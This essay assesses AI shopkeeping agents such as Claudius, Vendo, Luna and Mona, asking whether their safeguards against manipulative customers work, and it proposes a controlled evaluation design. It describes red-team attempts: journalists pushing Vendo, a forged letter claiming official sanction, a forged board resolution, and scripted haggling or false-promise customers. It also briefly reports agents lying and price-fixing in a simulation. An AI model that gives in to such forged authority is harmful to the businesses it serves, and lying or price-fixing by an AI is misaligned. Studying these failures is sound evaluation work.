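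The newsroom trial is the best check on whether the improvement came from the changes or from customers growing tired of trying, because the reporters were fresh and tried both the old and the reworked setup. The reworked shop resisted for a while before giving everything away, which suggests that the changes together made it somewhat harder to exploit. The comparison may slightly understate the improvement, since the reporters had already practised on the old setup. But the trial tested all the changes at once, so it can't separate their effects, and the published accounts don't give the number of attempts or concessions under each setup.

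In 2026, before a Fortune conference, another group of journalists, about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters, used an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, whose job was to buy essential items for attendees. They immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused requests for edible insects, firearms and marijuana. One editor had Claude write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and included an instruction to treat the request as officially sanctioned, but Vendo rejected that too.

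This may be progress since the forged board resolution. But Petersson was relieved that illegal goods weren't so easy to get from an AI, which suggests that the letter backed a request for something forbidden, and Claudius was already good at refusing dangerous goods in phase one. A forged letter asking for 30% off a phone charger would have been a closer comparison, but Lichtenberg doesn't report one. Vendo also didn't do well at ordinary work. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and rushed to order everything the night before the conference.

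### What Anthropic credited and what it counted

| Change | What the operators claimed | Before-and-after count of concessions? | What else changed or could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models | A major change; by 2026, fewer prices that were too low | No | Instructions and tools |
| Firmer instructions | Fewer unwise discounts | No | Staff pressed less for deals |
| Price and delivery check | Among the most impactful changes | No | A new browser and newer models |
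| CRM and cost records | Meant to prevent sales at a loss | No | Instructions and research tools |
| Payment links | Lower risk from dishonest customers | No | Staff switched to other tricks |
| Parallel branches | Better customer service | No | The number of requests may have fallen |
| CEO agent | Not much help, perhaps a hindrance | Yes, but only as relative changes | Instructions, models and customers' habits |
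| Merchandise agent | A more successful addition than the CEO | No | In-house engraving and a different product mix |
| More machines and offices | None about concessions | No | New customers, with all locations combined |

Anthropic thus published counts for a change it considered a disappointment, but none for the procedures it ranked near the top. One likely reason is that Seymour approved or denied requests from Claudius, and those decisions could be counted. A price check leaves no similar record, because nobody writes down the low quote Claudius would have given without it.

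Counting discounts would also miss most of the effect of a price check, because a discount counts the same whether the sale makes or loses money. In the hypothetical example of the cube that costs the shop $115, a 25% discount loses $55 if the shop quoted $80 without checking prices, but still leaves a profit if it researched the price and quoted $230.

Anthropic's ranking is compatible with its numbers, because better quotes could have produced most of the profit while discounts fell for some other reason and refunds offset part of the savings. The operators read many of the conversations, so their opinion of what helped deserves some weight. But they didn't publish the share of quotes below cost before and after they introduced the check, a fairly simple figure that could have supported their opinion.

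The lack of counts may also make the other changes look better than they were. Seymour looks worse because Anthropic counted refunds and credits as well as discounts, though without the discount figures it might have looked like a complete failure. Nobody has published the same figures for the price check, which made customers wait longer. Some of them may have changed their minds while waiting and asked for refunds.

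### Andon Labs' public shops

Andon Labs has since opened two businesses to the public. Their customers haven't spent months practising on the agent, so records of what they asked for and got would be useful evidence. The accounts published so far mostly cover overheads, odd purchases and a lack of customers.

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 under an agent named Luna. According to Observer, Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started with $100,000, a corporate credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It later estimated the shop's monthly operating costs at about $14,300 and its monthly revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, which might not cover even the rent.

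By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, as an SFGate reporter found on a visit described in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna's estimates imply a monthly loss of $6,300 to $8,300, or roughly $31,500 to $41,500 over five months, so ordinary running costs are enough to explain nearly the whole decline. Discounts could have contributed to the low revenue, but the shop's lack of customers is a simpler explanation.

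Customers at Andon Market have a chance to haggle. The reporter had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone because the human clerk wasn't allowed to sell it. The purchase was slow, and Luna at first heard "lollipop", but the reporter doesn't describe any attempt to lower the price. The only giveaways in the account are pins and stickers, which shops often hand out. Two visitors took some home without buying anything. Luna also fired an employee for reasons that included charging snacks to the store's credit card, a loss not caused by a persuasive customer.

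Backlund told Observer that Luna was good at setting prices. That fits his impression that newer models quote fewer low prices, but it isn't evidence of how Luna responds to a customer who argues.

The Stockholm café is even less informative about Claude, because its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. The café took in about $1,068 in its first week. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* later reported more than $5,700 in sales since the mid-April opening, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending went to one-time setup costs.

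Mona also made wasteful purchases that no customer had prompted. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs, quoted on Willison's blog (2026). In November the café was still unprofitable. On most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and Mona's tokens often cost as much as or more than the day's revenue, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

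Early on, somebody offered to pay in advance for 300 coffees to give away. A quiet café would have done well from this order at the menu price, but it could have lost money at a steep bulk discount. The request might have become a useful case, but Observer doesn't report Mona's answer.

Anthropic's report on the office shop doesn't mention tokens among the costs that Claudius had to cover. If the shop's profits leave out token costs, nobody can compare them directly with the café's, and the tokens used in a night of messages about eternal transcendence wouldn't have reduced the shop's reported profits.

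In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform behind its agents, to other organisations through a waiting list. According to the Russian-language article *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), Andon Labs' own vending machines, shop, café and radio stations already run on Pion, and the projects on the platform still lose money. The announcement includes no figures on discounts, refunds or free items. Pion could eventually let Andon Labs switch a single safeguard on or off in many similar businesses, which it could not do with the office shop alone.

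### A test that would separate the effects

Andon Labs already works this way in its simulation. The founders told Latent Space that they give every model the same simple tools and system prompt, and that they try not to change a benchmark after releasing it, because rerunning all the models is expensive. Any difference in results then comes from the model, or at worst from a prompt that suits one model better than another. When they varied the prompt instead, they could see how much its wording affected lying and price-fixing. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly compared ordinary prompts with stronger ones for their negotiating agents.

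A test of Claudius would run the same scripted customers through setups that differ by one change. The six obvious candidates are the newer model, the firmer instructions, the price check, the cost records with the CRM, the payment links, and the CEO. Trying every combination would take 64 setups. A smaller design needs 14: the phase-one shop, six versions of it that each add a different change, the complete phase-two shop, and six versions of that shop that each remove a different change.

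The design needs to test both adding and removing changes because safeguards can overlap. Suppose the firmer instructions and the CEO would each, alone, stop Claudius from giving away a $20 item. Adding either one to the phase-one shop would save $20, but removing either one from the complete shop would make no difference because the other would still block the gift. Someone who only tested removals would wrongly conclude that neither safeguard worked.

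Some customers should just want a snack. Others should beg for a discount over ten or more messages, claim that Claudius had promised one, forge a note from the owners, or demand refunds, some of them deserved. Fixed messages would keep the customers identical between runs, but a fixed reply can stop making sense if Claudius answers unexpectedly. A language model playing the customer could adapt, but its messages would vary more between runs, so each script would need repeating.

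With 20 scripts run ten times each, every setup would face 200 conversations, or 2,800 across all setups. If the conversations were independent, about 93 per setup would be enough, by the usual statistical standards, to detect a fall from 50% to 30% in the share that end in a concession. Runs of the same script resemble each other, so 200 per setup is sensible.

The tally should record two dollar amounts for each sale. The concession is Claudius's original quote minus what the shop keeps after any discount, refund or credit, and the loss is how far that final amount falls below the item's cost, if it does. If Claudius quotes $230 for the cube and sells it for $172.50, the concession is $57.50 and there is no loss. If it quotes $80 without a price check and the customer pays without arguing, there is no concession, but the shop loses $35. A price check should mainly reduce losses, and a good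 CEO should reduce concessions. The tally should also include every deserved refund that Claudius withholds.

Scripted customers don't share information as colleagues do, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. A trial in the real offices could address both problems. Claudius already runs in separate branches for separate conversations, so Andon Labs could assign half the staff to branches with a CEO and half to branches without one. It would have to assign people rather than conversations, because someone refused by one branch could try another, and it would have to keep the two groups' shared memories separate. Colleagues would still talk, and a discount in one group could prompt demands in the other. But both groups would see the same products in the same weeks, and boredom should reduce their requests about equally, so the drop in requests would not be mistaken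 for Claudius becoming firmer.
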